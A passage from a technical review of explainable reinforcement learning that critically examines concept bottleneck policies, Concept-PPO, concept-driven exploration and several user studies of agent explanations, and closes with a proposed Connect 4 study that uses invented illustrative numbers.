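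Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced each one's cluster with five others in turn, for a total of 2,500 overrides. The policy's move changed in 69.4% of them. He presents this as evidence that the concepts cause the agent's decisions, but that already follows from the design, since the policy has no other information about the position except perhaps which moves are legal. The experiment does show how often different clusters lead to different moves.

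The second experiment is an *ablation*, which disables one part of a system to measure its importance. Whenever a position fell into a given cluster, the program played a random legal move instead of the policy's choice. Before the ablation, the policy won all its games against GnuGo, a free Go program. Disabling cluster 16, which covered 15.4% of positions, reduced the win rate to 51.8%. Disabling cluster 47, which covered 33% of positions, reduced it only to 90.6%. Therefore, how often an agent uses a concept is a poor guide to the concept's importance.

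It's less clear why cluster 16 matters. It may contain positions where almost any random move loses, whatever the policy has learned about them. Pravetz also describes 51.8% as close to random play, but a fully random player won only 3.5% of games.

A high win rate against GnuGo on this board doesn't show that the clusters capture much about Go, because one of Pravetz's other agents put every position into a single cluster and its policy still won 98% of its games. The clusters also changed considerably when Pravetz repeated the sorting with a different random start. In Breakout, an Atari game in which the player has to track a moving ball, the same method did no better than random play.

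### Hidden information in a named concept

The quality of a bottleneck policy's explanation depends on how accurately its concept names describe what its units contain. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training requires each unit to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too, which is called *leakage*.

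Suppose a Connect 4 policy has one unit for "opponent threatens to win". It outputs 0.91 when the threat is on the left and 0.97 when it is on the right. A user reads both numbers as "threat", but $f$ uses the difference to decide where to play, so the explanation leaves out part of the reason for the move. Correcting the unit can also make the policy play worse, because setting it to 1 erases the information about the side.

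Almudévar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with computer-generated images. The task was to name an object's shape, but the concepts covered other properties of the scene. An ordinary concept bottleneck model still got the shape right 99.9% of the time on one dataset and 100% on another. This was possible only because its units contained information beyond the concepts they were named after.

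Their remedy, the *Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model*, adds a third term to the training loss. For a yes-or-no concept, this term pulls the unit towards 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from that target. Training also adds random noise to the unit, which hides small differences in its value. If the unit is always near 3 when there is a threat, $f$ can't use it to locate the threat.

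The strictest form of the remedy removed all measurable leakage on the two datasets of computer-generated images. Accuracy then fell from 99.9% to 24.9% on one and from 100% to 30.1% on the other, as it should when the concepts don't contain the answer. On bird photographs, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, the remedy barely reduced leakage. Correcting concepts generally became more useful, whereas correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model sometimes increased its errors.

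These tests involved only image classifiers, but the objection applies to policies too, and some are more prone to leakage than others. Raman and colleagues deliberately pass on the unrounded concept predictions to preserve information, which could allow leakage. SCoBots calculate their relations with fixed formulas, so a distance can't contain any other information. LICORICE passes on only the most likely value of each concept in four of its five tasks, which removes differences like the one between 0.91 and 0.97.

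Rounding doesn't guarantee that the concept values match their names, however. In Pong, Ye and colleagues also tested a simpler method that labelled only the first 5,000 states. The resulting policy earned 98% of the possible reward although 54% of its concept values were wrong. Some of these errors may be tiny, since a ball position off by one pixel counts as wrong. But $f$ may also have learned to work with consistently wrong values. In that case, a user who corrected them could make the agent play worse.

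The tag experiment suggests testing for leakage by removing a necessary concept. If the reward hardly falls, the policy is probably getting the information from somewhere else. When Zabounidis and colleagues left out angles and distances, the win rate collapsed, which is some evidence that the remaining concepts weren't leaking that information.

### Corrections by programs and by people

In the experiments on concept interventions, a program always knew which concepts were wrong and what their correct values were:

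| Study | Where the errors came from | What the program corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Zabounidis and colleagues | The policy's own predictions | Usually every concept, at every step |
| Ye and colleagues | Noise added to the concepts | One concept after another, most useful first |
| Raman and colleagues | Mostly predictors with little training | A random half of the concepts |

These tests show that a policy acts better when it receives better concepts. To get the same effect, a person would have to notice the error, know the right value and enter it before the agent acts. In DoorKey, they would have to check 12 concepts at every step, and a fast game would leave no time for this. People also make wrong corrections, which none of these simulations included.

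In Bogani and colleagues' sparrow experiment, a third of the participants never interacted with a concept, even though the pictures were still. A comparable test for policies would let one group pause an agent and change its concepts, while a second group could only override its actions. Someone who sees that the opponent is about to win in column 6 may find it easier to play there than to correct the concept.

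## Training agents on visual concepts

Concept bottleneck policies need the correct concepts for every state they learn from. In *Learning to Explain*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) had people mark the important objects in some game frames, then trained a network to mark the rest. Like State2Explanation, their Concept-PPO system is reported to help both the agent and people. It scored higher than an ordinary agent in five of six Atari games, and most of 30 participants preferred its explanations. But it's unclear what raised the scores, and no participant had to use an explanation to predict the agent's behaviour, find a mistake or play the game.

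### From annotated frames to an action

The concepts are objects on the screen, such as the two paddles and the ball in Pong. Annotators marked which parts of a frame the agent should consider and which object each part showed. A separate network, the *attention guider*, learned from these frames to mark new ones.

The paper mentions only "a few annotated game frames", without saying how many there were or how long they took to annotate, so we can't compare the effort with the 300 to 5,000 labelled states that LICORICE needed. It also doesn't report how accurate the attention guider was, although the agent is trained as if the guider's output were correct.

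The agent's own network, the *spatial concept transformer*, first divides each frame into patches. A frame of 210 by 160 pixels might become 336 patches of 10 by 10 pixels. The network then gives each patch a mask value between 0 and 1 that reflects its relevance to the decision, and multiplies the patch's data by this value, so a patch with a value near 0 has little influence on later steps. Next, it compares each patch with a learned vector for every concept. The resulting *attention scores* express how strongly the patch belongs to each concept, and the network calculates the action from these scores.

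Training minimises

$$L = L_{RL} + \psi\Big[\sum_p (m_p - m_p^*)^2 + \lambda \sum_{p,c} (a_{pc} - a_{pc}^*)^2\Big]$$

$L_{RL}$ is the loss of *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The mask value of patch $p$ is $m_p$, and its attention score for concept $c$ is $a_{pc}$. Asterisks mark the guider's labels, which are 0 or 1, and the second sum includes only unmasked patches. The weights $\psi$ and $\lambda$ set how much each kind of disagreement counts.

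Suppose a patch shows the ball, and the agent gives it a mask value of 0.8 and scores of 0.7 for "ball", 0.2 for "player" and 0.1 for "opponent". The mask adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expression in brackets. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores add 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. As with the text explanations that Lampinen and colleagues used, agreeing with the annotators lowers the agent's training loss but earns it no points in the game.

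### Where is the ball?

Concept-PPO's explanation is not a side output, because the action depends on it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}_a\Big(\sum_c w_c(s)\,\beta_{c,a}\Big)$$

Here $w_c(s)$ is the average attention score for concept $c$ over all patches, and $\beta_{c,a}$ is a learned number that measures how strongly the concept favours action $a$. The softmax turns the sums into probabilities. Ji and colleagues prove that reducing a concept's weight never moves the policy closer to the actions that concept favours, and they conclude that the weights explain the policy faithfully.

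The proof doesn't address a problem with the formula. Suppose the ball always fills one of the 336 patches and the agent labels every patch correctly. The ball then adds 1/336 to the weight of "ball" wherever it is, so the agent would choose its action with the same probabilities whether the ball was at the top or the bottom of the screen. No agent could play Pong well like that, yet this one scored 20.2 out of 21. If the program follows the published formula, its attention scores must deviate from the labels in ways that encode the ball's position. This would be the leakage that Almudévar and colleagues found in image classifiers. The weights would still determine the action, but a viewer who sees a patch marked "ball" wouldn't learn which property of the ball affected the agent's choice.

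### Six Atari games

Ji and colleagues compared Concept-PPO with PPO using an ordinary image-processing network. Both trained for 5 million steps and then played five test games.

| Game | PPO | Concept-PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 20.2 ± 0.8 | −2% |
| Seaquest | 438 ± 10 | 770 ± 18 | +76% |
| Space Invaders | 1,040 ± 24 | 1,232 ± 39 | +18% |
| Enduro | 218 ± 83 | 336 ± 90 | +54% |
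| Assault | 2,852 ± 886 | 3,415 ± 1,167 | +20% |
| BattleZone | 17,000 ± 5,357 | 28,200 ± 5,004 | +66% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 20% in the last five games, but its scores give an average of 47%. It also calls these improvements significant without naming a statistical test. In Assault, the difference is smaller than the spread of either agent's scores.

The margins probably understate the uncertainty, because they appear to show how much one trained agent's scores varied from game to game. Pong scores are whole numbers, and five games that ended 21, 21, 21, 20 and 20 would give exactly the published average and margin for PPO. Agents trained with the same method can differ a great deal, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

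*Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier comparison of networks, found that one network did well in Pong and Space Invaders although its attention maps were disorganised. Concept-PPO's scores are therefore little evidence that its explanations are good. Ji and colleagues examined the quality of those explanations in a user study.

### What 30 people saw in the explanations

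The participants, native English speakers recruited online, first chose the objects they considered most important in Pong, Space Invaders and BattleZone. They then watched videos with explanations and answered the question "Where do you think the RL agent is focusing on?" Ji and colleagues compared Concept-PPO with three other methods. Two were saliency maps, one of which calculates how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel, while the other alters parts of the image to see what changes. The third displays a network's attention without naming any concepts.

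To measure agreement, the researchers took the set of objects that more than half the participants considered important and the set that more than half thought the agent was focusing on. They divided the number of objects in both sets by the number in either. In BattleZone, participants considered the radar, the enemy and the crosshair important, but thought Concept-PPO's agent was focusing only on the radar and the enemy, so the agreement was 2/3. The same calculation on the published answers gives these values:

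| Game | Concept-PPO | Sensitivity map | Alteration map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Space Invaders | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| BattleZone | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Concept-PPO had the highest agreement overall, though one of the saliency maps matched it in Pong. But the comparison was unfair, because before participants answered the question about Concept-PPO, they learned which objects its agent had been trained to focus on and which colour stood for each. This practically gave them the answer, and they got no such help with the other methods.

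The result also depends on whether the annotators and the participants agreed on which objects in the game were important. In BattleZone, the annotators didn't include the crosshair among the objects they chose. Three quarters of the participants considered it important, but only 20% thought Concept-PPO's agent was focusing on it.

Participants also judged whether Concept-PPO had marked each object in the right colour. On average, 82% said it had, ranging from 55% for the command ship in Space Invaders to 93% for the ball in Pong and the radar in BattleZone. When asked to choose the best of the four methods, more than 70% chose Concept-PPO in Pong and Space Invaders, and more than 80% did in BattleZone. However, the instructions told them to prefer explanations that matched their own opinion and connected regions to predefined concepts. Only Concept-PPO used predefined concepts, so the second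 criterion practically ruled out the other three.

These answers show that people found the explanations sensible, but not that they understood the agent. Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents followed the opponent's paddle. An agent that did the same could still learn to mark the ball, because the annotators had marked it, and participants would probably have approved of its explanation. Asking participants what the agent would do once the opponent became invisible would have tested whether the explanation revealed such a shortcut.

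### Exploring where the mask is hard to predict

*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses visual concepts only to help the agent learn. Its method, Concept-Driven Exploration, replaces the human annotators with pretrained models. For the task "Open the microwave door", a language model outputs the relevant object, "microwave door handle". A vision-language model then marks the handle's pixels in each camera image, producing a *segmentation mask*.

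These masks are often wrong, so the agent doesn't receive them as input. It learns to predict them from the image, and its prediction error determines a bonus:

$$r = r_{task} + \eta \min(L_{mask}, 1)$$

$L_{mask}$ measures how far the predicted mask is from the vision-language model's mask, and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. If the agent predicts with a probability of 0.5 that a pixel on the handle belongs to it, the loss for that pixel is 0.69, compared with 0.05 at a probability of 0.95. An unfamiliar view of the handle therefore earns a larger bonus than a familiar one. When the handle is out of view, the correct mask is empty and easy to predict, so the bonus is small. The bonus encourages the agent to approach the handle and keep looking for new views of it, and it shrinks as the agent's predictions improve.

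The camera is on the robot's wrist and often doesn't show the object. The network therefore learns two representations, one for when the object is visible and one for when the robot has to search for it. After training, the agent uses its own predicted masks and no longer needs the vision-language model.

Mao and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks with sparse rewards: opening a microwave, turning a knob, flipping a switch, opening a cabinet and lifting an object. The comparison agents all used the same established algorithm for learning from images. One saw only the camera image. Others also received the mask as input, along with a bonus for the number of object pixels in view.

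With perfect masks, Concept-Driven Exploration had the highest success rate on the microwave and lifting tasks but not on the other three, which the researchers consider easier. When they randomly flipped pixels in the masks, the method did best on four tasks and tied for best on the microwave task. It also did best on the tasks where they trained agents with the vision-language model's masks. Producing those masks increased the training time from about four hours to eight. On a real robot arm, a policy trained in simulation lifted the object in 8 of 10 attempts, but the researchers did not report testing another agent for comparison.

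### How wrong can the masks be?

In a further test, the method succeeded at least 70% of the time on every task even when the masks were only 25% accurate. The success rate of an agent that received such masks as input dropped to 30% on the switch task. Another agent, which received the masks and also earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, never succeeded at the lifting task.

A vision-language model makes systematic errors. Random errors tend to average out over many images, but a model that always marks the wrong knob teaches the agent to look for the wrong knob. Mao and colleagues measured how well the model's masks overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.91 for lifting and 0.66 for the switch, but 0.23 for the microwave, 0.17 for the cabinet and 0.007 for the knob. The cabinet was easy for every method, so success there is weak evidence that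 an agent can tolerate bad masks.

Wrong masks could also distort exploration. If the masks change unpredictably from one image to the next, the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps earning a bonus for looking at something it can't learn. The researchers suspect a related problem in the knob task, where the agent did better with artificial errors in the masks than with perfect masks. Other knobs in view apparently made the correct mask harder to predict, which weakened the signal for exploration.

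*Escaping Local Views* (2026) proposes a similar bonus for teams of agents, based on errors in predicting how their concepts will change at the next step. The system learns its own concepts, so it doesn't depend on another model's masks, but the concepts aren't named in advance.

### Meaning, extra supervision or a different network

Mao and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their method to see which ones mattered. The table shows the success rates in percent:

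| Task | Full method | No bonus | Bonus for visible pixels instead | No representation for "not visible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 90 | 20 | 90 | 64 |
| Knob | 77 | 31 | 90 | 60 |
| Switch | 90 | 40 | 90 | 80 |
| Cabinet | 90 | 99 | 100 | 87 |
| Lift | 95 | 31 | 48 | 93 |
| Average | 88 | 44 | 84 | 77 |

The bonus made the largest difference, so most of the benefit seems to come from changing where the agent explores, not from learning to predict masks. Rewarding visible pixels instead worked at least as well on the four kitchen tasks but much worse for lifting. The researchers observed that agents with a pixel bonus tended to make the object look as large as possible instead of handling it. Some standard errors are above 20 percentage points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

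Ji and colleagues report no such tests, although Concept-PPO differs from ordinary PPO in both its network and its training signal. Training the new network with $\psi = 0$ would show what the architecture contributes without annotations. Having an ordinary network predict the guider's labels as a side output would show what the extra supervision contributes. Training the guider on frames in which people had marked irrelevant regions would show whether the content of the annotations matters.

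As with the sentences in State2Explanation, the names of the concepts make no difference to the agent. For the agent, a visual concept's meaning depends only on which regions people mark and which they group together.

A separate experiment tested whether it matters which regions an agent sees. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict the moves of human Atari players from as little of the image as possible. They used the resulting masks to hide most of the image from reinforcement-learning agents. Other agents saw the regions where people were predicted to look, based on eye tracking, or only what the first mask had hidden. Apart from the masks, the agents had the same design. Scores are averages over six games, on a scale where random play is 0 and an agent without a mask is 1:

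| What the agent saw | Share of the image's features | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 1.00 |
| Regions that predict human moves | 16% | 1.10 |
| Regions where people look | 16% | 0.52 |
| Everything except the regions that predict human moves | 84% | 0.68 |

The content of the mask clearly mattered, since agents that saw the 16% relevant to human moves did significantly better than agents that saw the other 84%. But they didn't do significantly better than agents that saw everything (p = 0.24), so hiding irrelevant regions may add little. The poor result for gaze suggests that a mask can match where people look without being useful to an agent, although Krauss and Yairi note that other ways of using gaze might work better.

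Their agents with the human-derived mask learned slightly worse than those without one in Seaquest, the game where Concept-PPO had its largest gain, 76%. The two studies used different algorithms and masks, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that attention to the right objects alone explains Concept-PPO's gain.

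## How tests of explanations differ and what they find

Most of Ji and colleagues' participants approved of Concept-PPO's explanations, but they never had to use one. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, 100 people had to work out an agent's goal from explanations. Only one of four methods helped them do this reliably, and they were often confident when they were wrong. The results show how far people's opinion of an explanation can differ from what they learn from it, which is a problem for testing explanations of any kind. None of the four methods explains decisions through named concepts, so the study can't show whether concept-based explanations work.

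### Guessing an agent's goal in Ms. Pacman

In Ms. Pacman, the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Energy pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different reward:

- 1 point for each dot
- 1 point for each energy pill and each blue ghost
- 0.5 points for each step survived
- −0.5 points for each step survived, so that the agent tried to lose a life as fast as possible

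Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation and chose one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions per method, for a total of 400 answers per method.

| Method | What participants saw | Correct goal |
|---|---|---|
| Similar video | The agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | Text and a graph of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
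| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The two methods that look ahead did best, which makes sense because an agent's goal becomes clear over many steps. But both came from earlier work by the study's first author, Mark Towers, so an independent test would be useful. The video is also close to a plain demonstration. No group in the study watched ordinary clips of the agents, so we don't know whether choosing a similar moment helped.

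Accuracy also varied widely between goals, which the averages do not show. With the reward forecast, people were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, but only about 30% of the time about the other three. That agent was the only one expecting negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign.

With the next-action sentences, people were right most often about the survival agent, at 46.5%. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, so someone who picked it that often without reading the sentences would still have been right about 36% of the time for that agent. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The researchers suggest that the parts of the screen people thought mattered for a given goal differed from those the network relied on.

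### Confident answers and correct answers

Participants rated their confidence after every answer and their understanding after every method. The table uses the published counts and combines "confident" with "very confident" and "unconfident" with "very unconfident".

| Method | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar video | 68% | 57% | 38% | 3.56 |
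| Reward forecast | 45% | 37% | 35% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 33% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 18% | 3.23 |

Across all four methods, people were right 38% of the time when confident and 29% when unconfident. Most of that difference comes from the video. Without it, the figures are 29% and 28%, so confidence barely predicted whether an answer was correct.

Relying on people's ratings of their own understanding would have been just as misleading, because it would have put the wrong explanation in second place. People rated the next-action sentences almost as highly as the video, although accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the sentences. They gave the reward forecast the lowest rating, although it led to the second-highest accuracy.

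The low accuracy may partly reflect how the researchers ran the survey. They included no attention checks after the introduction, and some participants wrote that the task or the explanations had confused them. The agents also made moves that didn't suit their goals. Better instructions might raise accuracy, but participants who found the task confusing should have been less confident. According to the researchers, two studies from 2023 also found that people were confident but performed poorly. In one, people were asked to choose the better of two agents, and in the other, to pick the rewards that mattered most to an agent.

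Concept-based explanations could make this test too easy, because a sentence such as "turns left to eat a blue ghost" almost states the goal. The test would be harder and more informative if two agents used the same concept for different purposes, for example if one ate ghosts for points and the other only to survive.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Participants in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* had to find out why an agent had gone wrong. The explanations they saw were generated images, again without named concepts. The agent had to make coffee from made-up recipes, with ingredients such as lava, so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. The researchers trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object and recorded what happened.

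A *world model* is a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. The researchers added a second network that learned from the same experience in reverse order. Given the action the agent should have taken and its result, this network generates an image of the situation in which the agent would have chosen that action.

All 70 participants watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. The explanation group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

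| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every row. But the agents had been trained on only one layout, so the generated images probably resembled the original kitchen. Participants could have found the change by comparing two pictures, without thinking about the agent. A third group given a picture of the original kitchen could have ruled this out.

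The case where a non-essential object was removed is the best test of whether people understood the agent. The recipe didn't require the object, so someone who reasoned only about the task had no reason to think it mattered, but the agent had come to depend on it through training. The explanations helped people notice this dependence, though almost three quarters of those who had them still gave the wrong answer.

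In this study, people with explanations were more accurate and also reported being more satisfied, finding the task less demanding and having more trust. They took about as long as the others. The added trust may not be desirable, since participants had only seen agents fail.

### Answering questions about several agents

Boggess and colleagues tested summaries of robot teams as well as answers to "why not?" questions. The summaries are diagrams of tasks rather than concept-based explanations. An arrow from task A to task B means A came first. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is uncertain. Boggess and colleagues compared these summaries with separate flowcharts for each robot, which left people to work out how the robots cooperated.

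Twenty people used both types of summary and answered six questions with each, such as whether one task must always come before another. They got an average of 4.25 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant difference. They rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness. That result is weak (p ≤ 0.04), because seven independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance about 30% of the time.

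The participants knew how many questions they had answered correctly when they gave these ratings, which makes the small difference more surprising. Boggess and colleagues suspect that people liked the flowcharts because the format was familiar. In another of their experiments, explanations that answered users' questions improved both accuracy and all seven ratings. Higher accuracy may therefore come with higher ratings in one experiment but not in another, even when the same researchers run both.

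People may also have answered some questions just by looking up the answer, because the new summaries came with a table of which robot did which task and a list of rules about the order of the tasks. Such a summary is useful if it stays on the screen, but the accuracy scores don't show that people could predict the robots' behaviour without it.

### Eight experts and a causal graph

Of these methods, the one tested in *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) is the closest to a concept-based explanation, because it uses features that experts have named. The researchers applied it to MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which two players gather resources, build units and attack each other. The features are counts, such as the number of enemy barracks. An arrow from "blue barracks" to "blue ranged units" means the program estimates that more barracks lead to more ranged units when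 the other features stay the same. The program draws an arrow only if at least 97.5% of its estimates of the effect have the same sign.

Eight people, each with more than seven years' experience of strategy games, rated the graphs. Their average ratings ranged from 3.75 to 4.75 out of 5, depending on the question. They didn't rate any other type of explanation on the same scales, so we can't tell whether they would have rated another type as highly.

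The experts also predicted what would happen next in a game. With the graphs, they were right in 8 of 8 cases. When they could instead look at earlier states and feature-importance scores, they were right in 4 of 8. If the 16 answers were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and draw no statistical conclusion. Someone with the graph could follow an arrow to answer one of their sample questions, which asks what friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units.

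One expert's comments show that a high rating can hide a difficulty. The expert found the graph's negative arrows in both directions between heavy and ranged units hard to understand until the experimenter helped. The arrows represented a trade-off, since resources spent on one kind of unit aren't available for the other. Both arrows disappeared when the researchers later applied a stricter threshold to a graph of the whole game, so the expert may have learned to read a relationship that wasn't robust.

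### Do people notice bad advice?

People who act on a program's advice need to recognise when it is wrong. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) tested whether users could do this, a year before the same researchers published State2Explanation. The advice came from a planning program, not a reinforcement-learning agent, but the program's explanations resembled concept-based ones because they gave the purpose of each action.

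The participants were 105 novices who played a restaurant game in which they had to deliver meals on time. Some received only a recommendation, such as "Chop the tomato." Others received a *subgoal explanation*, which added the meal the action was for, such as the salad. A third version listed every meal the action could contribute to, in this case the salad, the pasta and the veggie burger. For each version, one group got reliable advice and another got advice that was wrong about 15% of the time. A seventh group got no advice, and each group had 15 people.

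Researchers have to measure both how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice in such a test. Suppose a player receives 85 good recommendations and 15 bad ones. A player who follows them all scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who ignores them all gets the opposite scores, so neither measure alone shows whether a player can tell good advice from bad.

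The three groups with unreliable advice followed the good recommendations about equally often. In one of the two games, the group with subgoal explanations avoided significantly more bad advice than either of the others, but in the other game the difference was not significant. These results are encouraging but inconclusive, especially with only 15 people per group.

The errors were also of a type that the explanations made easier to spot. To create bad advice, the researchers replaced the right action with one for a different, later meal. If the salad was due first, the adviser might recommend chopping a tomato for the pasta. The explanation would name the pasta, and participants could see from the delivery times on the screen that the salad was due first. An unnecessary step for the right meal would have been harder to catch, because its stated purpose would have sounded sensible. Participants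 were also told to look out for bad advice, which people may not do in everyday use.

Everyone then played a final game without advice. Both groups given subgoal explanations delivered their meals with significantly less delay than the group given unreliable advice without explanations, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over people who had never received advice. In a separate test of preferences, 20 people chose the subgoal version most often, but they saw only good recommendations, so the test did not measure how the explanations help with bad ones.

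In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study of conversational explanations as evidence that textual explanations can lead people to rely too much on AI. This is more dangerous if the text is also inaccurate.

### Turning explanations back into rules

Some policies, such as small decision trees, are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. Saulières calls these explanations *intrinsic* and those added after training *post-hoc*. A post-hoc explanation may not match the policy, so researchers have to test its fidelity separately.

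Terra and colleagues do this by turning the text into a set of rules and letting the rules make the decisions. Their method has five steps:

1. Record about 10,000 steps of the trained agent's behaviour.
2. Replace each number in the state with a level, such as "low", "medium" or "high".
3. For each action, group similar states and keep the conditions that occur most often.
4. Put these conditions into a sentence, such as "I do this when the signal is weak and the tilt is low."
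5. Turn each sentence back into a rule that chooses the action whenever its condition is true.

Conflicts can arise because a level such as "low" covers many numbers. Suppose the recorded data contain 100 states in which a car's position and speed are both "low". The agent pushed right in 70 of them and left in 30. The same condition may then appear in the explanations of both actions. The rules give "right", the more frequent action, which differs from what the agent did in the other 30 states. If a state fits no condition, the rules use the closest one.

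The researchers can now count the states that no condition covers, the conditions that appear under more than one action, and the states in which the agent chooses the action that the rules specify. They can also use the rules to select actions in the task and measure the reward.

The rules worked best in MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The best version matched the agent's action 94% of the time and sometimes completed the task. The rules failed in Lunar Lander and CartPole. Terra and colleagues point out that a few mistakes at critical moments can ruin an attempt. If rules were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, they would get through 50 steps without an error only about 8% of the time.

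Rules can also agree with an agent at a high rate while missing one of its actions. With only two levels per feature, the MountainCar rules agreed with the agent 88% of the time, but only 63% when the researchers calculated agreement separately for each of the three actions and averaged the results. Such a gap would appear if the rules almost never chose a rare action. With five levels, both figures were 92%.

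The fourth environment was a simulated mobile network in which agents adjust the tilt of antennas. Terra and colleagues compared their explanations with those from Hayes and Shah's 2017 method:

| Source of the rules | Agreement with the agent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah's method, two levels | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| New method, two levels | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| New method, six levels | 78.9% | 9.94 |
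| New method, six levels, adjusted for fidelity | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| The agent itself | – | 11.08 |

The rules that earned the most reward were the ones that agreed with the agent least often. So an explanation can describe a good way to do the task without being the best description of how this agent does it. The most faithful version contained 20 conditions, most of which presumably combined several features. Terra and colleagues ran no user study, so it's unknown whether people could remember or apply that many.

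### How a helpful explanation can misdescribe the agent

Terra and colleagues had three language models write explanations from the recorded data, but the models left out information and made errors. They therefore used a fixed template for the explanations and a language model only to interpret users' questions.

An explanation can also match nearly all of an agent's actions and still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a Connect 4 agent has learned to play next to the opponent's latest token. That token usually creates the threat, so the agent's reply usually blocks it. If the agent blocks 95 of 100 threats in the recorded games, the explanation "blocks the opponent from a win" would correctly describe 95% of these moves.

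But someone who read this explanation would expect the agent to block every threat, including one the opponent created several moves ago. The agent would miss that older threat because the opponent's latest token is somewhere else. More recordings of ordinary games might not reveal this failure. Researchers would have to construct boards where the threat and the latest token are in different places, or change the agent's internal representation of the threat, as one can override a concept in a bottleneck policy.

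Zhang and colleagues explicitly present their graphs as models of the agent's behaviour in the recorded games and do not claim that the graphs recover its internal reasoning. In a smaller version of MicroRTS, the graphs predicted the agent's actions correctly 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. The test left out all states in which the graph had no arrow leading to the action, so it doesn't show how well the graphs describe the agent in general. The experts gave an average rating of 4.63 to the statement that the explanations helped them understand what the agents were doing. However, a user could easily take "what the agents were doing" to mean the agents' reasons.

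### A small study with three separate scores

The following design for Connect 4 would measure prediction, error detection and task performance separately. It requires two agents that both play well but act differently when they can either win immediately or block a threat. Agent A takes the win, while agent B blocks first, as an agent trained with fixed bonuses might.

The researchers divide participants into three groups. The first sees only the agent's moves, the second also gets a short list of tips about strategy, and the third reads a concept-based explanation of each move. Half of each group watches agent A and the other half agent B. Everyone then takes three tests without explanations or feedback, in random order:

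- *Prediction.* Participants see 12 new boards, each with one winning column and one blocking column, and choose the column their agent would play. Someone who knows the game but not the agent would get about 6 right, averaged over both agents.
- *Error detection.* Participants judge 12 recorded moves, of which six are mistakes according to a program that plays Connect 4 perfectly. The score is the share of mistakes they flag minus the share of good moves they flag, so flagging everything scores zero.
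- *Task performance.* Participants choose their own move on 12 other boards. A move counts as correct if the perfect program confirms that it doesn't worsen the result the player can force. Unlike the adjusted task score in State2Explanation, this measure gives no points for the concepts named in the explanations.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Prediction (of 12) | Mistakes flagged (of 6) | Good moves flagged (of 6) | Error detection score | Own correct moves (of 12) |
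|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 6.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| Moves and tips | 6.1 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 7.8 |
| Moves and concepts | 8.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 7.9 |

In this case, only the group given concept-based explanations predicted the agent's moves better than someone who knew just the game, so the explanations taught people something about that particular agent. The list of tips worked just as well for playing and spotting mistakes. If the third group had scored 6.1 on prediction instead, its other scores would show only that people had learned Connect 4. The grandmaster study couldn't distinguish learning about the agent from learning about the game.

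A study would need about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. With a strict correction for testing three measures, it would need about 84 per group, more than five times the size of the groups in State2Explanation. Participants should rate their confidence after every answer and rate the explanations at the end, before they learn their scores. The researchers could then check whether the people who felt they understood the agent were the ones who predicted it correctly.

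The researchers would also have to test the explanations against both agents before recruiting anyone. If a sentence gave the wrong reason for agent B's moves, the participants who understood it best might make the worst predictions.
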